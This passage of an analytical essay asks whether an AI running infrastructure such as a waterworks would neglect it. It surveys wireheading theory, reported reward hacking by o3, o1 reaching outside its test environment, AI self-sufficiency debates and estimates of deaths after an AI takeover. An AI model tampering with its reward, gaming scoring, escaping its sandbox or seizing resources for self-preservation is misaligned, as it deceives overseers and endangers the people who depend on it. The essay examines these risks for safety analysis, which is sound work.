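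Halting in Turing's sense is also the wrong test of whether an AI would stop maintaining infrastructure. An AI stuck in a useless loop never halts in that sense, but the pumps it was maintaining would still fail.

### Wireheading

Wireheading means securing a reward signal directly. The name recalls experiments in the 1950s in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains electrically. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but one that is intelligent enough realises that it can alter its sensors to always report the maximum reward.

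Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), analysed this with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent change its own inputs before it receives them. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box earns at least $P$, because the agent gets the full reward if the box is real. Not using it earns at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

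$$P > P\bar{r} + (1-P), \quad \text{or} \quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will cheat by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will cheat by the time it is 91% sure. So an agent that is doing well honestly may wait longer, but it will eventually cheat. The AI at the waterworks would be in the same position if its reward depended on pressure readings and it learned to write the readings itself.

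Ring and Orseau argue that agents seeking a goal or accurate predictions would use the box too, and that only an agent seeking knowledge would avoid relying on it, because it learns nothing from data it has made up. That wouldn't help the residents much, since a knowledge-seeking agent has no particular interest in their water. These arguments concern idealised agents that no real computer could run, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments aren't complete proofs.

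An agent doesn't wirehead if it values the state of the world instead of its reward. A chess program whose goal was to reach a winning position would gain nothing from a false report of one. But somebody has to define what the agent should value, which is hard for a goal like making people happy, and harder if nobody understands how the agent represents the world.

Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that learns what people value from its rewards, but may take an action only if two probabilities match in every state that could result: the probability $B(r \mid s)$ that it will receive reward $r$ in state $s$, and the probability $C(r \mid s)$ that the state deserves that reward. For example, if rigging its sensor would make the agent 99% sure of receiving full reward but only 30% sure that the state deserves it, the rule forbids the rigging. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent chooses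 among the permitted actions by the states they lead to, without trying to raise the reward itself. This shows that wireheading is avoidable in principle. But their model covers only one action and one reward, and they leave open how to give an agent reliable starting beliefs about what people value, so it isn't a finished design for a superintelligence.

A badly chosen scoring scheme might give an AI a reason to switch itself off. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) examines an ideal agent that knows how its environment works and for which being dead is worth zero. The agent avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, but seeks it if they are always negative. Suppose the waterworks AI loses a point for every household without water and never gains any. It expects a few faults every day, so it would score better by switching itself off than by working.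 If it started each day with enough points to cover the losses, it would stay on. An AI that cared about the households themselves wouldn't need the extra points, because it would expect more households to lose water if it switched itself off.

### Would a wireheaded AI go quiet?

Researchers disagree about what an AI would do after securing its reward. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it might stop acting on the outside world, or keep building more memory to hold an ever larger reward. An AI that stopped acting would no longer maintain infrastructure, while one that kept building memory might divert power and materials from upkeep.

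The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper gives a reason to doubt that the agent would simply go idle. Once something in the environment can alter the agent's code, the agent could lose its reward. In a special case they consider, any alteration would leave it with a program that always receives zero reward. The best strategy for a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box is then the same as for an agent that wants only to preserve its own code. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box with human drug use, but this agent can still reason and see what is happening around it.

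Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that when people reward an AI for a good result, it may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward rather than by the result. Nothing it observes can refute this conclusion, which gives it a reason to take control of the reward. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the three researchers conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

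I think the disagreement depends mostly on how far ahead the AI plans.

 

An agent that already receives the maximum reward can gain from extra resources only by making that reward last longer. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that something ends it, and seizing the power grid would cut this to 0.1%. For an agent that values all future years equally, the expected duration rises from 100 years to 1,000. An agent that cares only about the next day gains almost nothing, so it might as well stop acting. But a waterworks needs an AI that orders transformers two years ahead, and such an AI may plan equally far ahead to protect its reward. If an AI capable enough to be in charge wireheads, it therefore seems less likely to simply stop than to seize resources. Stopping would also be better for the residents, who could at least try to repair the pumps without interference.

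### Reward hacking in current models

AI models have sometimes cheated to score well instead of doing the task. In 2025, for example, METR reported that when OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program, it instead found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. The AI agents that Anthropic used for alignment research in 2026 also cheated in a small share of their attempts.

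This is good evidence that capable models can find ways to manipulate a score and will sometimes use them without anyone suggesting it. It supports the view in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that an advanced system designed to maximise reward could presumably find such tricks, since people can see how they produce reward.

This cheating is much weaker evidence that an AI would halt. The models cheated to complete a task and then went on to the next one, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a model that secured its reward and stopped working. Most models also receive no reward signal while they are in use, so they have no reward to seize. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training with rewards needn't produce an AI that wants reward. Rewards strengthen whatever behaviour came before them, so an AI trained to supply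 water might end up wanting to supply water, or wanting something else that accompanied it in training. The theory of wireheading applies most directly to an AI that wants the reward itself, and nobody knows how likely training is to produce one.

### Backups, separate systems and safe modes

A well-designed system wouldn't depend on one copy of one AI. If a copy crashed, another could take over, and a simple timer could restart any computer that stopped sending a regular signal. These measures should deal with most ordinary crashes, but not with a wireheaded AI that kept sending the signal while it ignored the pumps.

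Backups can also share the original fault. During the American blackout of August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio control room stalled. A backup computer took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Running different software on the backup helps, but less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. AI systems from different companies may have more in common than those programs did, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods.

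Turchin and Denkenberger suggest a less centralised design, like the internet's, which should resist faults better but might make conflict between AIs more likely. They also hope that a superhuman AI would find a way to recover from most faults, for instance with a safe mode. A spacecraft in safe mode typically turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. A waterworks could similarly return to its old controllers, which might keep it running for days or weeks. But there might be nobody who understands a halted superintelligence the way engineers understand a spacecraft.

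Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI is unlikely to halt at a late stage. They expect the danger from AI to peak between the first self-improving system and the moment AI gains global power, then decline. Their judgement seems reasonable for ordinary faults, since an AI that had run the world's infrastructure for decades would have survived many updates. It is less reassuring about causes that become more likely as the AI becomes more capable, such as finding a way to control its own reward.

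An AI that cared about people would also have a reason to prepare for its own failure. It could keep the old controllers working, build machines that people can repair, and regularly practise handing the plant back to human crews. These precautions would make the AI somewhat less efficient, so competition might discourage them, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to take them for the residents' sake.

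## Whether an AI would maintain the infrastructure for its own use

The strongest objection to the worry about neglect is that an AI depends on infrastructure too. It runs on chips that need electricity and cooling, and people make the chips, operate the power stations and repair both. An AI that let this infrastructure decay would eventually stop running, so even one indifferent to people would have a reason to maintain some of it.

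AI Impacts, a project that researches the effects of advanced AI, argues against the idea that an AI might suddenly kill everybody, on the grounds that nobody would be left to run the grid or replace the AI's processors when they wore out. The AI might believe it could learn to do this work itself, but its future would then depend on skills it had never tested. If it practised first, people could notice, because an experiment in chip manufacturing is much harder to hide than the AI's goals. *Silicon Leash*, an essay on a personal blog, estimates that a superintelligence would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years.

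The argument assumes that the AI cares about its own future, as AI Impacts acknowledges. An AI that only wanted a good score in this year's review might neglect a power grid that it would need in ten years. The argument also gives an AI less reason to avoid neglecting people than to avoid killing everybody. If an AI killed everybody, it would lose all its workers at once, whereas it could neglect a city that did nothing for it without losing anything.

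### From the data centre back to the mine

A data centre needs few people on site but depends on many who work elsewhere. If its cooling stops, the chips overheat within minutes. Its backup generators typically have enough diesel for a day or two. After that it needs fuel deliveries or grid power, and the grid would probably fail within hours or days without workers.

The chips also wear out. AI Impacts gives them about five to seven years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors in 2024, faulty processors and memory interrupted the work often enough to suggest that about 9% would fail in a year. At that rate half would be gone after a little over seven years. (Some of those faults may have needed only a repair, and chips that do less work should last longer.)

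To replace a chip, people have to do roughly the following, starting with the last step:

1. A packaging plant joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. Three companies, two Korean and one American, make nearly all of this memory.
2. A chip factory, or fab, builds the processor on a silicon wafer in thousands of steps. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced ones. A new fab costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build.
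3. The fab needs machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and it buys their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany.
4. Other companies supply the wafers, the gases and the light-sensitive coatings.
5. Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles. Much of the purest quartz comes from mines near one town in North Carolina, Spruce Pine, which a hurricane shut down for several weeks in 2024.

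Several of these suppliers have no ready substitute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that a company's market share can understate how much everyone depends on it. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) divides the whole chain, from mines to AI services, into 109 stages and counts 32 of them as chokepoints, where a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

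TSMC and ASML alone employ more than 120,000 people, who need food, water, housing and hospitals. An AI that depends on these workers therefore has an indirect reason to maintain ordinary infrastructure, at least in the towns where they and the suppliers' employees live.

### Self-sufficient AI

The objection would be much weaker if AI stopped needing human workers. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. They would need robots to repair their power supply and data centers. At first they could make more copies by using the same chips more efficiently, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and build new power stations.

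This milestone depends on both what AI can do and what work people have handed over to it. If an AI knew how to run a power station but people still did all the physical work there, it wouldn't be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the handover to happen within a couple of years of AI becoming capable enough, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own operations. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

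In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages that could apply to any industry. Today, a major industry would produce nothing without people. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could produce something, however little. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output.

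The gap between adequacy and supremacy matters for whether an AI would neglect the infrastructure people depend on. Suppose an AI has just reached adequacy in making its own chips and power, and would produce 2% of its current output without people. It could survive losing them but would still have a very strong reason to keep them working. That reason would weaken gradually as the share rose, and would disappear only when supporting the workers used more resources than they produced for the AI.

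### What Cotra and Lee disagree about

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (*Asterisk*, 2026), Cotra debated the timing with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10–20% chance that it would never arrive.

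Cotra and Lee disagreed partly about whether robots have bad brains or bad bodies. Cotra suspects the main problem is the brains, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. He accepted that poor hands might be tolerable if robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

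Lee put as much weight on repairs. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out isn't worth buying, whereas a human body can work for decades. This matters even more if no people are left to do the repairs. Let $T$ be the number of hours a robot works between breakdowns, and $h$ the hours of robot labour that each repair takes, including making the spare parts. Every hour of work then causes $1/T$ breakdowns on average, so the share of all robot labour that goes on repairing robots is

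$$\frac{h}{T}$$

If robots break down every 100 hours and each repair takes 20 hours, they spend 20% of their time repairing each other. If each repair takes 100 hours, they have no time left to maintain the power stations. Better hands would let robots do more kinds of repair, but complicated hands also have more parts that can break.

Unwritten know-how was another point of disagreement. Lee imagined that everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

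Something similar happened with Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. When the government wanted to make more in the 2000s, it had kept few records of the process, and most of the experts had retired. The new batches didn't work properly at first because the original process had relied on an impurity that modern cleaning removed. The original workers hadn't known the impurity was important, so even interviewing every one of them wouldn't have revealed the cause, which supports Lee. But engineers solved the problem within several years by experimenting.

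Cotra expects AI to acquire such know-how in two ways. Companies would train it on the tasks, because automating them is profitable, and it might learn well enough to pick up the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Such training seems plausible for the valuable jobs in a fab, but less so for jobs at the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the supply chain. She thinks general-purpose robots would have to do the suppliers' work.

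Trial and error in a fab is slow, however intelligent the experimenter. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, explains that a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and that a wafer can take months to finish the process. If a run takes three months, an AI can do only four in a row each year, although it can test many variations at once. The engineer guesses that even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and had capable humanoid robots, the growth rate of chip production would rise by only 20–30% over the next two or three years, which for advanced chips would mean about 17–18% a year instead of 14%. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could quickly build a new chip industry, but a slow industry could still be self-sufficient.

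### How many people AI would still need

AI might need fewer and fewer people as it moves from today's dependence to full self-sufficiency. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She asked Lee whether a large AI population might eventually need only thousands, working alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would need far more, because the remaining tasks would be spread across so many places. If robots did 99% of the work at a Chilean mine, someone would still have to be at the mine to do the other 1%.

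Suppose 30 million people sustain AI today and robots take over 99% of their work. The remaining 1% would require 300,000 people if they could do it all in one place. It would require many more if the work were spread across thousands of places, because many of them would spend most of their time waiting. If the AI industry's output grew tenfold with the same level of automation, it would need 3 million people even if they could all work in one place.

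These workers don't need to be experts. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace people, by telling workers with cameras and earpieces exactly what to do. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

An AI that needed the labour of 300,000 people would have a reason to keep them supplied, and perhaps their families. But they would be about 0.004% of the world's population, so the AI could neglect nearly everybody while still depending on human labour. How many people it needs and where they live therefore matter more than whether it still needs any.

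### Robots and automated factories in late 2026

Both Cotra and Lee said they would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, how capable they are and how fast they improve. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* cites a market research firm's count of nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. If companies ship 50,000 this year and annual shipments double every year, they will have shipped more than 100 million in total by the end of 2036. That total is about the lowest number Lee had in mind for replacing people, and the date is close to Cotra's ten years. But few products' sales double every year for a decade, and the total includes robots that will have worn out by then.

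Tesla has begun early production of its Optimus robot in California. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the line is meant to make a million robots a year, a rate Elon Musk expects to take a year or longer to reach. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that customers will have to wait until late 2027 and that the robot's hands still need work. Tesla plans to use 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots for training, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Musk sees no sense in selling a robot that fails after a few weeks, according to Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase*. He has an incentive to present Optimus favourably, so his admissions about hands and durability are better evidence than his production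 targets.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that humanoid robots at a Chinese car-parts factory worked for around 1,000 hours in a year and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. One worker could have loaded 60,000 parts in about 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work. A 98% success rate would mean about 1,200 failures, and presumably people had to deal with most of them. City News Service expects humanoids to need at least eight more years before they do more skilled jobs in car making, such as welding and painting.

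Other companies are also starting with simple tasks:

- Volvo is training robots to place parts in two fixtures at a factory in Belgium, and hopes to use them in production from mid-2027, according to eWeek's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot*.
- The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).
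- Figure, a robot maker, says its robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, up from 9% without its data on human behaviour. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, points out that this is still a long way from dependable housework.

The jump from 9% to 56% supports Cotra's view that better training can make existing robot bodies much more capable. The slow, simple work robots do in factories fits Lee's view better, and none of this evidence shows that robots could maintain each other for years.

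Robots needn't look like people, and chip making is already among the most automated industries. The Samsung engineer says the most advanced fabs run without human labour except for maintaining and repairing the equipment. Packaging and testing were much less automated at the time of *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era* (2023). Robots are also starting to help build AI hardware. City News Service reports that a Shanghai factory uses robotic arms to install memory cards in servers.

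The exception for repairs is the part that matters for neglect. A fab that needs people only when something breaks still needs them, and they are hard to find. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* reports an estimate that the American chip industry could have up to 157,000 unfilled jobs by the end of the decade, and says many of them take years of hands-on experience. The Samsung engineer is less worried, because an entry-level technician can be trained in as little as eight to ten weeks. Both can be right, since new technicians learn from experienced ones, but a shortage gives companies a strong reason to automate repairs too.

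The evidence makes it very unlikely that AI could do without human workers in the next few years. Forecasts beyond that depend mostly on robot reliability, for which there is little public data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could design robots and direct the people who build them. It argues that the shift away from human workers could speed up once robots could do nearly all skilled manual work, because factories could then build more factories without waiting for human labour.

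### Restarting from scavenged chips

An AI might be able to survive without the whole supply chain. In an online debate, one participant imagined that everybody died, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could build more robots from scrap and collect more chips and panels from empty houses, and each set would run another copy of the AI.

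The other participant objected that the grid would fail within days or weeks, leaving the chips without power. But the imagined AI wasn't connected to the grid, and solar panels can work for 30 years. Once this was clear, the critic agreed that such an AI could rebuild a supply chain, though painfully and slowly. The AI might not have to copy today's chip industry. Machines that draw patterns with a beam of electrons are far simpler to build than ASML's, but they are too slow to compete commercially. An AI with no competitors could make up for their slowness by filling enormous warehouses with them.

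The thought experiment assumes that one chip can run a very capable AI and that two robots can build more robots from scrap. Today's best models need many linked chips, and the second assumption takes for granted much of what Cotra and Lee disagree about. The outcome also depends heavily on how fast the robots multiply. Two robots that doubled their number every year would become a million in about 19 years. If doubling took five years, reaching a million would take about 95 years. By then, at a failure rate of 9% a year, hardly any of the original chips would still work. Chips in storage should last much longer, so the AI might survive, but solar panels left on roofs would be long past their expected life.

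Even if it worked, this would be a terrible plan for an AI that already had millions of chips and a functioning economy, because it would lose nearly all its computing power for decades. The thought experiment therefore weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Such an AI might survive letting everything decay, but it would probably still lose more that way than by maintaining the infrastructure.

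### What AI needs and what people need

An AI that needs a power grid may not need all of it. Data centres usually connect to high-voltage lines, while most homes get their electricity through local lines, which make up roughly nine-tenths of the length of the American network. An AI could maintain the power stations and high-voltage lines while neglecting the local lines that supply homes.

| Area | Mainly AI needs | Both need | Mainly people need |
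|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Connections and backup power for data centres | Power stations, their fuel and high-voltage lines | Local lines to homes |
| Water | Very pure water for fabs, and cooling water | Rivers, reservoirs and large pumps | Safe tap water and sewers |
| Transport | Deliveries of chips and servers | Ports, railways and main roads | Food deliveries and local roads |
| Industry | Advanced fabs and robot factories | Metals, transformers and ordinary electronics | Farms, fertiliser and medicine |
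| Communications | Links between data centres | Long-distance cables | Phones and home internet |

As long as an AI depends on human workers, it also needs the systems in the last column wherever those workers live. If robots replaced the workers, then of the systems that help people, the AI would have its own reason to maintain only those in the middle column.

The middle column could also shrink. An AI might build its own solar farms or nuclear reactors, cool its chips in closed loops that reuse the same water, and move its factories to a few well-protected sites. It would have a reason to leave a shared system once a separate one became cheaper or more reliable. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the same separation would let the AI stop supplying people's water once its factories no longer used it.

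An AI might also want to separate for its own safety. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI that wants to preserve itself has a reason to end its dependence on people, because people could otherwise shut it down. They expect a mutually beneficial deal between people and such an AI to last only until it is able to take over. If so, the dependence that protects people now would also encourage an AI to remove that protection. (Whether it would then leave people enough to live on is a separate question.)

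Some data centres already generate part of their own electricity. xAI, for example, has used on-site gas turbines to power its data centres in Memphis. They still depend on gas pipelines that other people use and maintain, and on human technicians to keep the turbines running. On-site generation can help the neighbours today by leaving them more of the grid's power. But if a data centre eventually needed nothing from the grid, an AI running it would have one less reason to care whether the grid worked.

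### Competition for electricity today

Even a well-maintained shared system can leave people short if something else takes most of its output. If a grid can deliver 1,000 megawatts and data centres take 900, homes that need 300 will be 200 short, although every transformer is working. An AI's need for the grid does nothing to prevent this kind of diversion.

Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the total, and expected this to more than double to around 945 by 2030. Those figures include ordinary computing as well as AI. The share is higher in the United States, where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated it at 4.4% for 2023 and projected 6.7–12% by 2028.

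The pressure is greatest where many data centres want to connect to the same grid. By late 2025, companies had asked to connect more than 200,000 megawatts of large new loads in Texas, mostly data centres, although demand on the state's main grid had never exceeded about 86,000 megawatts. Many of those projects will never be built, because developers often apply in several places and build in one, but grid planners still have to decide which requests to take seriously. In August 2026, Texas paused approvals for new data-centre demand.

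PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago, pays power stations in advance to be available when demand is high. In December 2025 it couldn't buy enough capacity to meet its reliability target for the year starting in June 2027, falling about 6,600 megawatts short. Data centres accounted for most of the growth in expected demand. The shortfall leaves less margin for a cold spell or a failed power station, though it doesn't mean there will be blackouts.

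Demand from data centres can also delay repairs to the grid. In 2025, American buyers typically waited more than two years for a large transformer. Data centres are only one cause, along with ageing grids, new wind and solar farms, and a shortage of factories, but a utility replacing a burnt-out transformer has to wait in the same queue as other buyers.

People have sometimes given industry priority over other users. In west London in 2022, developers learned that some new housing might have to wait until the mid-2030s for a full electricity connection, partly because data centres had already reserved capacity. Officials later found a way for many smaller developments to go ahead. During a drought in 2021, Taiwan's government stopped supplying about a fifth of the island's irrigated farmland to save water for homes and industry, including the chip factories. It compensated the farmers.

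People make all of these choices today. Companies decide to build data centres, utilities agree to supply them, and governments decide who has priority when supplies are short. So the figures show that AI and households compete for some of the same scarce supplies, but not that any AI is trying to take electricity from people. People can still set limits, as Texas did with its pause. A Texas law passed in 2025 also lets the grid operator have large new data centres cut off in an emergency. If an AI operated the grid, it could be the one deciding whether to do so.

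## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would leave people enough to live on

If a self-sufficient AI no longer needs people to work for it and is indifferent to them, it has no reason to keep a region's water running. But it might want the land the residents live on, or decide that they are a threat, and then they would face worse dangers than untreated water. Or it might have so many resources that looking after the residents would take only a tiny fraction of them, in which case even very slight concern could be enough for it to do so. Neglect is a likely outcome only if neither of these happens.

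### The price of sunlight

People who want AI to develop as fast as possible sometimes argue that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to them in 2024, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep the Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. If $R$ is the Earth's radius and $d$ its distance from the Sun, both in metres, the share of the Sun's output that would escape through the gap is

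$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.4 \times 10^6)^2}{4\,(1.5 \times 10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. Even if he gave away $77 at a time for no reason, he would run out of money after 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on.

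This seems right as a claim about a completely indifferent AI, but the size of the solar system makes little difference. Eight billion human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts, which is a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could therefore spare that much energy without using any other planets. Having more planets wouldn't make an indifferent AI start to care about people.

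The argument also assumes that the AI wants nearly all of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky thinks AI companies will select for ambition, because a company would consider an AI content with one small solar panel a failure and build a different one. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 in which the program that o1 was meant to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface left open, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret file.

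That is good evidence of persistence, but somebody had set o1 the task, and the task ended once it had the file. An AI would have reason to capture every watt of sunlight only if it had a goal that more energy always helped it achieve. Yudkowsky expects an AI with a hundred messy goals to have at least one like that, which is plausible, though nobody has tested it.

If he is right, the result is a side effect rather than neglect. But building that many collectors would presumably take years, even for a superintelligence, while a waterworks can run out of chlorine in weeks. If the AI stopped maintaining infrastructure when it started building, many of the people who depended on that infrastructure could die before the collectors visibly changed the sky.

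### Removing rivals

Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives two more reasons why indifference could be deadly. One is that living things contain energy the AI could use. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight it receives in a day. This is a weak motive, because the AI would gain only about ten days' worth of sunlight, and only once.

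His better reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to monitor them for ever while they tried to evade it. He and Yudkowsky also make this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that the energy they used wouldn't be large compared with what the person's own body uses. If each guard takes 100 watts, three guards for each of eight billion people would need 2,400 gigawatts. That is about two-thirds of the world's electricity today, but very little for an economy a thousand times larger. So a mature superintelligence could easily spare the energy to guard people, while one that had only just taken over might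 not be able to.

The AI also might not have to watch everybody to prevent rivals. Training a superintelligence would probably take a great many advanced chips, so an AI that controlled the few factories able to make them could prevent rivals without hurting anyone. But letting the power grid decay might also work, because people without electricity can't train anything. An AI that let the grid fail for this reason would no longer be merely indifferent, though residents would lose power either way.

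### An AI that leaves

In a scenario that Turchin and Denkenberger call "AI ignores humanity", the AI moves its activities elsewhere, probably into space. It leaves behind an "AI nanny" to stop people from building another AI or space weapons. At first, life on Earth goes on much as it does now. Later the AI's engineering might shade the Earth or expose it to radiation from starship exhausts. People would also face engineered diseases and asteroids without advanced AI to help them.

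This is probably the purest case of neglect anyone has described, but Turchin and Denkenberger are too optimistic about how it would begin. Life would go on as before only if people were still running their own infrastructure. If the AI had been running the waterworks, its departure would leave them without an operator, and the nanny might forbid the kind of control software people needed to replace it.

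Turchin and Denkenberger expect even an otherwise indifferent AI to sterilise the Earth if people tried to build a second AI or attack its solar collectors. It might do so in advance if people seemed even slightly dangerous. The AI might also stay on Earth, which has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. The Earth's water, volcanoes and living things have concentrated many useful elements into ores that asteroids lack. Still, Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI is less likely to kill people for their atoms than researchers once thought, partly because it could have many reasons to keep them alive.

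### How much kindness would be enough

In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that it gave no quantities. He guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everybody. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, which is almost nothing to an AI with billions of years ahead of it. With so little at stake for the AI, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether it let people live.

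Human societies spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many things they barely care about. A trillionth is about $100 a year for all of humanity. Christiano thinks people would give well over a millionth of what they have to protect weaker creatures. He finds it odd to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind than humans, the only highly intelligent minds we have observed. An AI's preferences will probably be a messy mixture, and training puts hardly any pressure on it to lose a preference for kindness that takes so few resources to satisfy.

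Soares answered that most of the many ways to care about weaker creatures wouldn't leave people alive and well. An AI might grant wishes that ruined the people who made them. Or it might use the resources for something it liked better, as a person who could satisfy every fish for $5 might prefer to turn the fish into wiser creatures. Christiano replied that a kind person who saw that a creature hated the proposed help would try something else. Soares then shifted slightly towards the view that an AI would keep people alive but alter them.

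Christiano seems right that nobody should be 99% sure that an AI would have no kindness at all. But a single example of a species that is kind is weak evidence that an AI would be, and he conceded that long training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

The kind of concern an AI has for people also matters more for neglect than for the sunlight argument. One reply to Soares suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, and so leave people alone because they were already there. That would be enough to keep it from bulldozing the places where people live, but people who depend on the AI for their water would be harmed if it left them alone. To save them, it would have to care enough to keep working for them, at least until they could do the work themselves.

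### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on these possibilities in 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If an AI that goes against its developers' intentions seizes effectively all power, he thinks about half of the people then alive will die on average, and gives human extinction a 25% chance. He breaks the estimate down roughly as follows:

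| Cause | Deaths short of extinction or including it | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industry destroys people's surroundings | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The struggle for power | About 25% of people on average, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% |

Most of the chance of survival in these estimates comes from the AI caring slightly about people. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, so the chance of a sufficient motive is about 70%. He thinks keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. But it might keep them in shelters while its industry boiled the oceans, so people could survive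 without the cities and farms they have now.

These are guesses, and Greenblatt calls them low-effort notes. A reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%, because developers who managed to instil it would probably have prevented the takeover too. But the reader's example shows how slight concern could work. Suppose the AI counts each death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Eight billion deaths would then cancel out the gain from eight million stars. The AI would delay its expansion to avoid those deaths, but it wouldn't give people more than they needed to survive.

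Redwood Research's figures also don't measure how likely neglect is, because none of the three causes is a failure to maintain infrastructure. Greenblatt's definition of a takeover also excludes power that the AI gets by paying or trading with people and largely keeping its side of the deal. The AI would probably come to run a waterworks in this way.

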